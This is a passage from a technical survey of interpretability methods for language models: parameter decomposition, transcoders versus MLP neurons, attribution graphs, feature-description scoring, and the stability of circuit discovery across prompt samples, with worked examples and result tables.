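where each part i reads one direction, Vᵢ, from its input and writes one direction, Uᵢ, to its output. Δ is whatever the parts leave over, so the sum always equals the original matrix. The parts keep the model's own architecture and nonlinear functions, which a transcoder replaces with its own.

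Splitting up a matrix is easy, and the hard part is finding pieces that the model uses separately. For each token, VPD works as follows:

1. A second network predicts an importance g between 0 and 1 for every part.
2. The program scales each part by a number between g and 1, so it must keep a part with g = 1 but may weaken or remove one with g = 0.
3. It chooses these numbers partly at random and partly by searching for the combination that does the most damage.
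4. Training minimises the resulting KL divergence from the original model, while other terms in the loss keep the importances low and encourage each part to be active on few tokens.

The search for damaging combinations catches parts that cancel each other out. Suppose one part adds 5 to a logit and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, so a method that only removes all the supposedly unimportant parts together could discard them both. VPD may also remove just one, which changes the logit by 5, so it has to treat both as important.

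VPD split 24 matrices of the 67-million-parameter model into 38,912 parts. About 10,000 of these remained in use, and an average of 205 were important for any one token. Keeping only the parts with an importance above zero raised the loss from 2.71 to 2.94. Partially ablating the unimportant parts at random instead raised it to 2.84.

The KL divergence rose with longer searches for the most damaging combination of parts, from 0.83 with 20 steps to 3.8 with 80 and 25 with 160. So not every combination of the parts that VPD labels unimportant can be removed without damaging the model, although Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness might not be desirable. Their results come from a model about half the size of GPT-2 small, and they don't show that the method would need only a manageable amount of compute for a large one.

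### Using the model's own neurons

Using a model's existing MLP neurons as the dictionary takes less compute than training a new one, but researchers turned to transcoders largely because a single neuron often responds to unrelated things. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) tests how much transcoders improve on MLP neurons when one keeps only each neuron's strongest activations.

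In recent models, a neuron multiplies two weighted sums of its input, one of which first passes through a nonlinear function. The product can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and different inputs produce each case. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore count each neuron as two features. For each token and layer, they keep the activations with the largest absolute values, usually 32, 64 or 128 of them, and set the rest to zero.

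On its own, this gives a poor substitute. In Gemma 3 4B, the KL divergence was high and the FVU was above 100%, which is worse than always predicting the average. They then trained a linear map for each layer to correct the output of the remaining neurons. Each map has about 6.6 million weights (2,560 × 2,560), compared with about 1.3 billion per layer for a transcoder with 262,144 features.

With the correction, the neurons had a lower KL divergence than the transcoders but a much higher FVU across several models. Adding more trained terms lowered the FVU without improving the KL divergence. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that part of what transcoders learn helps to reconstruct the MLP output but does not affect the model's behaviour.

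However, the comparison does not isolate the choice of features. The loss for the linear maps included the KL divergence, whereas transcoders normally train on reconstruction alone. The maps also trained on the web text collection that the test passages came from. Bushnaq and colleagues' results show how much the training objective can matter. Adding the same linear maps to the transcoders, with the same training, would show whether the neurons themselves are better.

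The paper's other comparisons don't depend on this correction. Many transcoder features were near-copies of single neurons, with a cosine similarity above 0.6 for both their input and output directions. Two thirds of the way through Gemma 3 27B, such features made up 37% of the dictionary and 83% of all feature activations. In Gemma 3 1B, they made up 6% of the dictionary and 58% of activations. They were rare in early layers.

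These near-copies were also the features most likely to return when Shabalin and Piotrowski trained again from a different random start. In a transcoder with about 32,000 features, 9,800 reappeared, and 7,600 of those matched a neuron. In one with a million features, only 22,000 reappeared, about as many as the 20,480 features that the layer's own neurons provide.

Transcoders did better than neurons on specific concepts. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases such as "public health", Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for the best feature and checked whether the passage that activated it most contained the phrase. It did for 76% of phrases with a transcoder and almost none with neurons. A researcher who wants a feature for one particular phrase may therefore still need a transcoder, even if neurons are enough to reproduce the model's predictions.

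### The same predictions from a different computation

A substitute that gives the wrong predictions leaves something out, but one that gives the right predictions may still compute them differently from the model. Suppose the model's answer depends on a quantity A, and another quantity B equals A in every test passage. A substitute that uses B instead of A will match the model on those passages, but if something then changes A and leaves B alone, only the model's answer will change.

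A CLT can also make correct predictions while misrepresenting the model's steps. Suppose the model computes A in layer 1 and uses it in layer 2 to compute B. The CLT's layer 1 features can write directly to layer 2's output, so they could produce both A and B. A graph of its features would then show one step where the model takes two. Shabalin and Piotrowski found some preliminary evidence of a related problem in two public CLTs. The more a feature relied on writing to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93.

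Besides checking predictions, researchers can compare the slopes of the transcoder and the MLP block. These slopes make up the Jacobian, a table of how much each output number changes for a small change in each input number. Two functions can agree at a point and have different Jacobians there, just as two curves can cross at different angles. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured how similar the two Jacobians were, on a scale where 1 means they differ at most in overall size. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the similarity was about 0.3. The transcoder features that match neurons reached 0.3 by themselves, while all the other features together reached 0.05.

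The sparsified neurons matched or outperformed the transcoder in the later layers, even without the linear correction. They have an advantage on this test because they use the block's own weights. The test also covers only small changes, so it gives little evidence about what happens when an experiment switches a feature off completely.

How closely a substitute must match the original model depends on how researchers use it. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) replaced every MLP block in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with a transcoder and analyzed only the modified model. They trained a classifier to detect wrong reasoning steps from the structure of the feature graph. On arithmetic it reached an AUC of 0.92, compared with 0.76 for the best method that used only the model's outputs or activations. A classifier needs only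 a reliable correlation, so this result would be useful even if the transcoders computed their outputs differently from the blocks they replaced. But explaining why the original model made a mistake would require the two computations to match.

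## Testing feature graphs and descriptions by intervention

Transcoders can reproduce a model's predictions without computing them the same way. Researchers who use transcoders to explain an answer want to know which features influenced one another and what each feature represents. They can estimate the influences with gradients and have a language model describe the features. They can check the estimates or the descriptions by changing features in the original model and observing the effects.

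### Building an attribution graph

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses attribution graphs to explain single answers by an 18-layer research model and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The nodes are the input tokens, the features active at each token and the output logits. Each edge gives the direct influence of one node on another.

The graph can't come straight from a replacement model, because replacement models are too inaccurate. When the team's largest cross-layer transcoder (CLT) replaced every MLP block of the 18-layer model, it gave the same top token as the model on only about half of the test prompts. They therefore correct the replacement separately for each prompt:

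1. Run the original model and save its attention weights, its normalisation factors and the output of every MLP block.
2. Replace each MLP block with transcoder features.
3. Add a constant error term to each block's output, equal to the difference between the true output and the features' output.
4. Hold the attention weights and normalisation factors at their saved values.

The corrected model reproduces the original's activations and logits exactly on that prompt because the error terms supply whatever the features miss, so the match is not evidence that the transcoder is good. If an MLP block writes 3.0 and the features write 2.7, the error term is 0.3. A transcoder that always writes 0 would get an error term of 3.0 and also match exactly. The graph includes the error terms as nodes without incoming edges, so any path traced back to one ends there.

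With attention and normalisation fixed, the input to each feature is a weighted sum of the outputs of earlier nodes. The edge from source s to target t is

A(s→t) = aₛ wₛₜ

where aₛ is the source's activation and wₛₜ is the change in the target's input per unit of that activation. A source with an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 contributes 2. One backward pass from a target gives all its incoming edges. The program blocks the gradient at every MLP output, so each edge contains only direct influence and the indirect routes appear as paths through other features.

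A full graph takes one backward pass per active feature. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)* (Chen, He and Mesgarani, 2026) reports an average of 4,188 active features per prompt, over all tokens, in a public CLT for Llama 3.2 1B. At that average, the graph would take 4,188 backward passes, while patching the connection between every pair of features separately would take up to 8.8 million runs. Patching each feature once would also take 4,188 runs and would measure the feature's total effect in the original model, but it would not separate the routes by which that effect travels, as the graph does.

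Building only part of the graph saves more. Ameisen and colleagues' method can start at the output and repeatedly expand the features with the most influence on it so far. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes a limit of 7,500 feature nodes, set partly because larger graphs fit poorly in memory. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) adapted the method to the image generator FLUX.1, where a graph has about 10,000 nodes. They stop after 1,000 backward passes, which take about 40 minutes on one H100. These figures exclude training the transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT with two million features for Gemma 2 2B takes 210 H100 hours.

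Even a partial graph is too large to read, so the next step is pruning. The program takes the absolute value of every edge and rescales each node's incoming edges to add up to 1. With A for the resulting matrix, the influence of each node on every other along paths of any length is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

By default, the program keeps the nodes that account for 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges that account for 98% of what remains. The table shows how different node thresholds change one graph, for a prompt that asks for an acronym.

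| Influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

### Scores from inside the graph

The completeness score is the share of incoming edge strength that comes from features and input tokens instead of error terms. Nodes with more influence on the output count for more, and pruned nodes count as errors. The replacement score is a stricter measure, the share of the total influence on the output that can be traced back to the input tokens.

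Suppose a graph has one chain, from "Dallas" to a "Texas" feature to a "say Austin" feature to the logit of "Austin". If every node after the first gets 90% of its input from the chain and 10% from an error term, completeness is 0.9. The replacement score is 0.9³, or about 0.73, because each of the three steps loses a tenth of what remains.

Graphs with shorter paths tend to have higher replacement scores. For one prompt in the 18-layer model, completeness was 0.80 with a CLT and 0.78 with per-layer transcoders, but the replacement scores were 0.61 and 0.37, respectively. On another prompt, the average path length was 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. If each step in a graph loses the fraction implied by its completeness score, paths of these lengths would give replacement scores of about 0.60 and 0.40, so path length alone could explain most of the gap.

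A shorter path isn't necessarily more accurate. When the 18-layer model completes "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contains a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row, which the CLT collapses into features in layer 1. In the per-layer graph, Copenhagen and Denmark features also reinforce one another over several layers. If the original model does this too, the CLT graph misrepresents it, as Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge, even though the CLT graph would have a higher replacement score.

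Both scores are computed from the graph's own edges, so they measure how much the graph leaves unexplained but don't test whether the rest is correct. They also don't always improve when the substitute's predictions become more accurate. In *The Circuits Research Landscape*, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) further trained transcoders for GPT-2 on the model's output distribution. This made the predictions more accurate, lowering the KL divergence from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705.

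### Changing a feature in the original model

An independent test changes a feature's contribution in the original model, computes the downstream effects with the original MLP blocks, and compares them with the graph's predictions. This is harder with CLT features because each writes to many layers. Adding the change at every layer could count it twice, since the change at layer 2 may already cause part of the change at layer 3. Ameisen and colleagues instead compute the altered MLP outputs once for a range of layers, hold them fixed, and recompute only the later layers.

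Some of the graph's predictions are almost certain to hold. If feature A has a direct edge to feature B, then changing A's output changes B's input by the amount on the edge, because that is how the edge is calculated. The test is informative when it checks whether B then affects a later feature C and the output as predicted.

In a test on 20 prompts, researchers ablated every feature in the graph and measured the effect on the features after it. The rank correlation between the influence computed from the graph and the measured effect was 0.72. This figure may overstate the accuracy for longer paths if it includes direct neighbours, whose effects are nearly guaranteed. Influence summed over all paths also predicted changes in the output better than direct edges or activation size did.

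A stricter test is to make the same change in the corrected replacement model and in the original, then compare all the activations that follow. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The differences grew with each further layer, and the predicted size of an effect could be badly wrong even when its direction was roughly right. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this happens because the original model adjusts its normalisation after a change and the replacement model can't. The graph is therefore more reliable for ranking nearby effects than for predicting the size of distant ones.

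Their study of addition gives a more specific test. For "36+59=", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku has one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the features for the 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, keeping the tens digit and changing the last digit to that of 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The interventions supported the separation into paths, but their effect on the last digit wasn't always as predicted.

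These experiments leave several choices to the researchers. They usually changed whole groups of similar features and used the range of layers with the largest effect. Setting a feature to zero often wasn't enough to change the answer, so they reversed its sign. In the acronym example, reversing the "say _A" feature at its original strength had little effect, and the predicted effect appeared only at five times that strength. They also kept the original model's attention weights fixed during the interventions, so the tests can't reveal errors caused by fixing those weights in the graph.

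Mazur and colleagues let attention respond to the intervention. Only the MLP block containing the changed feature ran through its transcoder, and the rest of the image generator ran as usual. For ten experiments, annotators compared images made with and without the intervention, without knowing which was which. Where three people labelled the same images, their agreement (Cohen's kappa) was 0.71 to 0.80, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Changing features chosen from the graph corrected the model's habitual choice of colour more often than changing the target feature alone. It also destroyed the object less often than changing features chosen because they were active at the same time. The team had built about 150 graphs and kept those from which they could form a testable hypothesis, whether or not the intervention later worked. The results therefore show that graphs can lead to useful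 interventions, but don't measure how often a typical graph does.

### What the graphs miss

When the attention weights are fixed, the graph omits any step that determines where the model attends. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". The model attends to the earlier "Sally" because it follows "Aunt", but the graph shows only that the earlier "Sally" contributes to the answer. Likewise, the graph for a multiple-choice question traces the answer to the letter of the correct option without showing how the model identified that option. Such graphs can still score highly because fixed attention doesn't count as an error.

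Error terms cause a more visible failure. When the model refused a malware request written in scrambled capitals, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors, so the team couldn't trace where the refusal came from. Graphs also omit inactive features, which can matter. In Haiku, features for well-known people suppress "can't answer" features. The model answers a question about Michael Jordan partly because the "can't answer" features are off, but the graph omits them because they are off. Comparing it with a graph for an invented name, "Michael Batkin", reveals them.

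Other groups have found similar results in open models. Lindsey and colleagues describe graphs for Gemma 2 2B in which "Dallas" activates "Texas" features and then "say Austin" features, along with a direct path from Dallas to Austin. In Llama 3.2 1B, researchers found features for clause boundaries, and intervening on them changed how the model continued an ambiguous sentence. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the method to Gemma 3 4B, which also accepts images.

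The replications have similar problems. Lindsey and colleagues report that there are often too many error terms to trace the important steps. Other research suggests that models represent numbers on a helix and add them by rotation, but the graphs show a table of separate features for particular pairs of digits. Each feature may be right for its own prompts while the set hides a simpler general rule.

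### Sparse feature circuits

Sparse feature circuits, introduced by Marks, Rager and colleagues, use SAEs instead of transcoders. The SAE's reconstruction error stays in the model so that the output doesn't change, and both features and errors become nodes. Gradients or integrated gradients estimate how much each node matters, usually over a set of prompt pairs, such as sentences with singular and plural subjects. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues report that RelP finds circuits about as faithful as those from integrated gradients, but with less computation.

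In a sparse feature circuit, the original attention heads and MLP blocks still connect the features, so each edge is an approximate measurement of the original model. The edges in an attribution graph are exact, but they measure a substitute model. Researchers can test a sparse feature circuit by ablating the features outside it, as they would with a circuit of heads. But if the reconstruction errors stay in place during the test, some of the circuit's faithfulness may come from information that no feature describes.

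### What a description can predict

A graph of features explains little until someone knows what the features represent. Describing a feature can involve up to three claims: that the description predicts when the feature is active, that the feature affects the output, and that the description correctly identifies this effect. Most automated scores test only the first claim.

In simulation scoring, which researchers at OpenAI introduced in 2023, a language model reads a feature's description and predicts the feature's activation on every token of some passages. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations. For "The train to Paris was late" and the description "European capitals", the model might predict 10 for "Paris" and 0 for the other five words. If the true activations are 8 for "Paris", 1 for "late" and 0 elsewhere, the correlation is 0.99.

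Paulo and colleagues proposed two tests that require less computation than simulation. In detection, the language model predicts which whole passages activate the feature. In fuzzing, some tokens are marked, and the model predicts whether they are the ones that activate it. For ten passages of 32 tokens, simulation requires 320 predictions, while detection and fuzzing each require only ten yes-or-no answers. Scores from both tests correlate with simulation scores, though imperfectly. Detection is the least precise about which tokens activate the feature. For a feature that is active only on the word "the" in articles about Paris, the description "the city of Paris" could pass detection but would fail a fuzzing test that marked "the".

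A high score on any of these tests doesn't show that the model uses the feature. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) cites a finding by Heap and colleagues that scores can be similar for trained transformers and transformers with random weights. Some features of a random network can respond predictably to certain words even though the network has learned nothing.

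A description can also predict a feature's activity well but be wrong about the feature's role. Ameisen and colleagues thought a feature represented sums ending in 5, when it was actually for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. The two are easy to confuse in ordinary text because a 5 follows in both cases. They noticed the mistake only because they could check the feature on every pair of two-digit numbers. Such an exhaustive check isn't possible for a feature related to, say, refusing a request.

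### Describing only the features that matter

Describing and scoring every feature can cost more than the analysis requires. Chen and colleagues spend about $0.0235 per feature to write a description with GPT-5.2 and check it with GPT-5 mini. That is more than 100 times what Paulo and colleagues estimated for writing a description alone, although the two estimates use different models. At Chen and colleagues' price, describing and checking all 524,288 features of the CLT for Llama 3.2 1B would cost about $12,300, while covering only those active on one prompt would cost about $98.

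PIE therefore first selects the features that matter for a task. It uses attribution patching and adds up the estimates for all the layers that a feature writes to:

S = Σₗ (Δa · Wₗ) · ∇ₗM

where Δa is the difference in the feature's activation between the two prompts, Wₗ is what the feature writes to layer l and ∇ₗM is the gradient of the score there. PIE keeps the K features with the largest absolute values on each prompt, counting a feature again for each token where it is active. One forward and one backward pass are enough to score all the features.

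An optional second stage looks for features that matter mainly in combination. If two features each recover 0.1 of the score alone and 0.5 together, their synergy is 0.3. PIE measures the synergy between features near the cutoff and a sample of eight features it has already selected, then promotes the near-cutoff features with high synergy.

The table gives the KL divergence between the original model and a replacement model limited to the selected features, on the Mary-and-John task (IOI).

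| Selection | Llama, K = 50 | Llama, K = 100 | Llama, K = 200 | Gemma 2 2B, K = 50 | Gemma 2 2B, K = 100 | Gemma 2 2B, K = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIE with synergy | 1.22 | 1.12 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| PIE, gradient only | 1.33 | 1.13 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| RelP for CLT features | 1.32 | 1.15 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| Patching one at a time | 1.26 | 1.24 | 1.22 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
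| Largest activations | 1.59 | 1.52 | 1.32 | 1.29 | 1.25 | 1.18 |

Patching works well for the first 50 features and then hardly improves. Chen and colleagues found that only about 185 features in Gemma and 255 in Llama had any measurable effect when patched alone, so the ranking of the others was random. They attribute the lack of measurable effects to features compensating for one another. Thousands of effects of exactly zero would still be surprising. Rounding may have erased some small effects, as it did in ACDC at low precision.

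Even with synergy, circuits of 50 features recovered only 30% of the logit difference in Llama and 34% in Gemma. With 800 features, they recovered 76% and 90%. Small circuits can also omit features that help explain the behaviour. For example, one feature in the IOI circuits is active on the "and" between the two names, and it was kept at K = 100 but not at K = 50.

Chen and colleagues emphasise that 50 features chosen with synergy match the KL divergence of 75 chosen without it, which cuts the cost of descriptions by a third. This saves about $0.59 per prompt, or less when prompts share features, before counting the extra model runs needed to measure synergy. Pruning alone saves far more. At K = 100, 2,000 IOI prompts needed descriptions of only about 4,400 different Llama features, which cost $103. But the prompts all follow similar templates, so a more varied set would probably involve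 more features.

The descriptions were checked on Wikipedia sentences and on text that a language model wrote to match the descriptions. All three description measures test when a feature is active, and the KL divergence tests whether the selected features together reproduce the output. Neither kind of test shows whether a description identifies its feature's effect.

### Using descriptions to redirect an answer

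Birardi and Paulo test that third claim with probe prompting, which labels the features in a graph and then uses the labels to choose an intervention. They say an experienced researcher takes about two hours to read one graph by hand. Their program builds and labels a graph in 14 to 24 minutes on a single small GPU.

The method checks where each feature is active in four or five short prompts about the concepts in the original prompt. For "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", one feature was active on "is". In the other prompts, it was also active on "the" and "as", but always just before "capital", so the program labelled it "Say (capital)" rather than as a detector of the word "is". Fixed rules then group features with the same label and role. For this prompt, they put 458 of 1,182 features in eight groups, including "Texas", "Dallas" and "Say (Austin)".

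Birardi and Paulo test the labels by trying to make Gemma 2 2B give the answer to a different prompt. They suppress the features labelled with the original city, state or capital and amplify those labelled with the new ones, without freezing attention. If the labels are right, switching from Indiana to Minnesota features should make the model answer "Saint Paul" to a question about Fort Wayne, and it does.

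The control uses the same number of random features in each layer, drawn from outside the labelled groups. The strength could be tuned for both methods, and a swap is successful in the table if the new answer appeared in the continuation.

| Question | Swaps tried | Labelled features | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a city's state | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Author of a character's book | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
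| Founder of a product's company | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First name of a work's painter | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

The random features often disrupted the original answer, and in three of the four sets of questions they suppressed it more than the labelled features did. But they rarely produced the intended new answer. Checking only whether the answer changed would have missed this difference. Birardi and Paulo developed their rules mainly on the state capitals, so the results for books are better evidence that the labels work on new questions. The low rate for painters could be due to the labels, the graph or the transcoder, and the experiment can't separate these.

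A second control ignored the labels and chose features by their influence in the graph, matching the total influence of the labelled set. It succeeded in 4.2% of the swaps for capitals and 4.4% for books, so high influence alone doesn't explain the result. In a separate test with Dallas as the new city, the automatic groups changed the model's answer to Austin for 40 of 49 other states, while groups that people had labelled by hand did so for 38.

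The swaps are weaker evidence for the intermediate steps. Each result is the best of seven combinations of city, state and capital features, and the capital features include those that directly promote the new answer. Amplifying "Say (Austin)" can produce "Austin" even if the model never uses its "Texas" features. Birardi and Paulo found that leaving out the city features raised the success rate by 14 to 33 percentage points compared with using all three groups, so the most effective interventions often skipped the first step of the reasoning.

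## Repeating the analysis on new data

The feature swaps worked far better on some questions than on others, so a result from one set of prompts may not hold for another. This matters for analyses meant to use less computation, because the simplest way to do that is to use fewer prompts. The number of prompts researchers can drop depends on how much the result changes from one sample to another.

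### An effect estimated from a sample

The effect of patching an edge varies from prompt to prompt. Researchers usually want the average effect over all prompts of a certain kind, and they estimate it from a sample. The estimate can be wrong because the sample is unrepresentative (sampling error), or because a fast method gave inaccurate effects for the sampled prompts (approximation error).

Suppose an edge's exact effect averages 1.0 over all possible prompts, with a standard deviation of 0.5 from prompt to prompt. A gradient method estimates the same effects at 0.6 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.6. The standard error of an average over n prompts is the standard deviation divided by √n. With 25 prompts, the standard error is 0.10 for the exact measurements and 0.12 for the estimates. With 2,500 prompts, both standard errors are ten times smaller, but the gradient method's average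 is still 0.4 too low.

A circuit search turns such averages into yes-or-no decisions, which can magnify small errors. Suppose the circuit has room for one more edge, and the two candidates have true average effects of 1.0 and 0.9, each with a standard deviation of 0.5 across prompts. If the effects vary independently, the weaker edge will have the higher average in 24% of samples of 25 prompts, even if each effect is measured exactly. With 100 prompts, this falls to 8%.

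### From varying effects to varying circuits

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) measured the exact effects of GPT-2 small's edges on individual prompts for the Mary-and-John (IOI) and greater-than tasks. The standard deviation of an edge's effect was often about half its mean. With EAP's gradient estimates, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. The estimates varied less in absolute terms, but their means were smaller by a larger factor.

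Some of this variation is real, since an edge can matter more on one prompt than on another. It also matters less for averages than for single prompts. With 100 prompts, a standard deviation of half the mean gives a standard error of 5% of the mean, and one equal to the mean gives 10%. EAP would therefore need about four times as many prompts for the same relative precision, but the extra compute is small compared with patching every edge. The variation mainly causes problems for edges near the cutoff.

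To see how the variation affects whole circuits, Méloux and colleagues repeated the search with EAP-IG, the multi-step version of EAP, on 100 bootstrap samples from the original prompts, on new datasets of the same kind, and on reworded prompts. They measured the overlap between two circuits with the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. The table shows some of the results. The figures in brackets are the percentage of prompts on which the circuit's answer differed from the model's.

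| Model and task | Bootstrap samples | New datasets | Reworded prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 0.67 (11%) | 0.88 (3%) | 0.89 (1%) |
| Llama 3.2 1B, IOI | 0.39 (66%) | 0.86 (15%) | 0.88 (16%) |
| Llama 3.2 1B, greater-than | 0.42 (21%) | 0.74 (24%) | 0.64 (22%) |
| GPT-2 small, subject-verb agreement | 1.00 (8%) | 1.00 (6%) | not run |
| Llama 3.2 1B, subject-verb agreement | 0.66 (80%) | 0.80 (77%) | not run |

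The average overlap across all models and tasks was 0.56 for bootstrap samples, 0.79 for new datasets and 0.80 for reworded prompts. Bootstrapping gave the least stable circuits, which is odd because a bootstrap sample is meant to imitate a new sample of the same size. For IOI in Llama, the circuits disagreed with the model on 66% of prompts after bootstrapping but only 15% with new datasets. A difference this large suggests that the experiments differed in something besides the resampling, perhaps the number of prompts.

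Some of the unstable circuits also matched the model poorly. In a comparison of seven search settings on the instruction-tuned version of Llama, the IOI circuits had only 3 to 12 edges and disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts. These searches failed in different ways, so the low overlap between their circuits doesn't show that good circuits would vary as much. Results for GPT-2 small were more consistent. Across 330 greater-than circuits found with different data and settings, only 464 of the 32,491 edges appeared at all, and 94 of those 464 appeared in at least 30% of the circuits.

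Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap across at least 100 bootstrap samples is above 0.8. Of the eight combinations of model and task for which they report bootstrap overlaps, only subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small passes. They stress that instability can come from small samples or approximation error, so it doesn't prove that the model has several equally valid circuits.

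### A steadier estimate and different templates

A better estimate can remove some of the instability. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) changed how EAP-IG combines its steps. EAP-IG multiplies an activation's total change by the average gradient, while their method, CEAP, multiplies each step's gradient by the change in that step and adds the results. Suppose an activation rises by 0.9 in the first step, where the gradient is 1, and by 0.1 in the second, where it is 3. EAP-IG gives 1 × 2 = 2, while CEAP gives 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2.

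CEAP and EAP-IG were each run on four samples of 1,000 prompts for each sentence template. CEAP's circuits overlapped across samples at least as much as EAP-IG's, with similar faithfulness and about the same computation. At least some of EAP-IG's instability therefore comes from its estimate rather than from the model.

Differences between templates were much larger. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups whose single-prompt circuits had almost no overlap. Wu and colleagues conclude that the model uses different circuits for different templates. If so, averaging over templates would mix several circuits, and adding more prompts in the same mixture wouldn't separate them. But low overlap doesn't show that one template's circuit would fail on another. Showing that would require testing each circuit on the other template's prompts.

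### Different circuits with the same function

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of cross-test, varying only how common the words were. The task was to copy a word from earlier in a random sequence, so after "A B C D … A B C" the model should produce "D". They sorted words into four bands by frequency in the training data and added a control condition that mixed the bands. They then ran ACDC, which tests edges one at a time, on three separate samples per condition in five Pythia models, which produced 75 circuits.

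Circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands. The table also shows how often circuits from the two rarer bands gave the right answer on the two more common bands, and vice versa.

| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Rarer-word circuits on commoner words | Commoner-word circuits on rarer words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 43.1% | 29.3% |
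| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 91.8% | 86.1% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96.5% | 91.7% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 92.5% | 83.4% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 92.1% | 71.7% |

In Pythia-1.4B, two circuits for words in the same frequency band overlap by only 0.39. A circuit for rare words and one for common words overlap by about 0.37, so almost all of the difference between them appears without any change in word frequency. The low overlap is therefore weak evidence that the model handles rare and common words differently.

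The team then examined the edges that appeared in only one condition. When added to the edges shared by all conditions, these edges helped 81% to 97% as much on other bands as on their own, depending on the model. They should have helped much less on other bands if they did something specific to their own. Only 1% to 2% of these single-condition edges appeared in all three samples. In the four larger models, the edges shared by most conditions were enough to reach at least 99% of the circuits' accuracy.

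But the circuits are not fully interchangeable. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits for more common words were right on only 71.7% of rarer words. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, since the circuits for rarer words are larger and contain most of the edges in the circuits for more common words. A smaller study of subject-verb agreement supports this explanation, as its circuits for rarer words were not consistently larger, and the circuits for more common words transferred better in four of the five models.

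Finding no difference is informative only if the test could have detected one, so the team trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from memory after another. Direct ablation confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two rules, and the circuit tests detected the difference.

They also compared each of the 75 circuits with 100 random sets of the same number of edges, and every circuit did better than all 100. This shows that not just any set of that size would do, but as with Khadka's random circuits, the test is easy to pass because the random edges did not have to connect.

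### Looking for alternatives on purpose

Repeating a search may miss alternative circuits if it tends to find the same one. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) therefore trained masks over edges with an added penalty for reusing edges from earlier circuits. In GPT-2 small, they found two IOI circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that both chose the right name every time. The circuits shared 96 edges, or 4.1% of the edges found in either. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46.

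Across 20 such searches, the circuits contained 7,382 different edges, of which only 11 appeared in every circuit. Each circuit contained about 3% of the model's edges, so 20 random sets of that size would almost certainly have no edge in common. With only the 11 shared edges, the model still gave the right name more than 90% of the time. These edges therefore look very much like a common core, although Chen and colleagues take their small number as evidence against one.

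Three of these edges were enough for 86.7% accuracy. They form a single path from the input through the first MLP block and one attention head to the output. The circuit includes only the head's value input, and with everything else set to zero, the head would attend equally to every word. Wang and colleagues found that this head normally lowers the scores of names it attends to. It would therefore lower "John" more than "Mary" because "John" appears twice. If this is how the circuit works, it solves the task by counting names, and its accuracy is little evidence of how the full model solves it.

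Searches that excluded all three edges never reached 80% accuracy on IOI as a whole, but they did find accurate circuits for each order of the names separately ("Mary and John" or "John and Mary"). As with Wu and colleagues' templates, what looks like one task may involve more than one circuit.

The number of alternative circuits also depends on how strict the test is. When Chen and colleagues ran Edge Pruning several times on IOI to match the model's full output distribution, the two least similar circuits had an overlap of 0.34. When the circuits only had to favour the right answer, the lowest overlap fell to 0.06. Many circuits can favour the right name over the wrong one, but fewer can also reproduce the model's confidence and its predictions for other words.

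A circuit's success in isolation does not show that the model can rely on it when another circuit is removed. When Chen and colleagues removed the 1,158 edges of one circuit, the rest of the model chose the right name only 46% of the time, about as often as by guessing, even though it still included 93% of the other circuit's edges. Either the other 7%, which the two circuits shared, were essential, or the remaining parts of the model interfered.

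### Testing circuits against chance

The difference between two circuits is easier to interpret if we know how large a difference chance alone would produce. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) introduces statistical tests for a single circuit. Each test rejects its null hypothesis if the results would be unlikely were it true. Depending on the test, rejection counts for or against the circuit.

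| Test | Null hypothesis | What rejection means |
|---|---|---|
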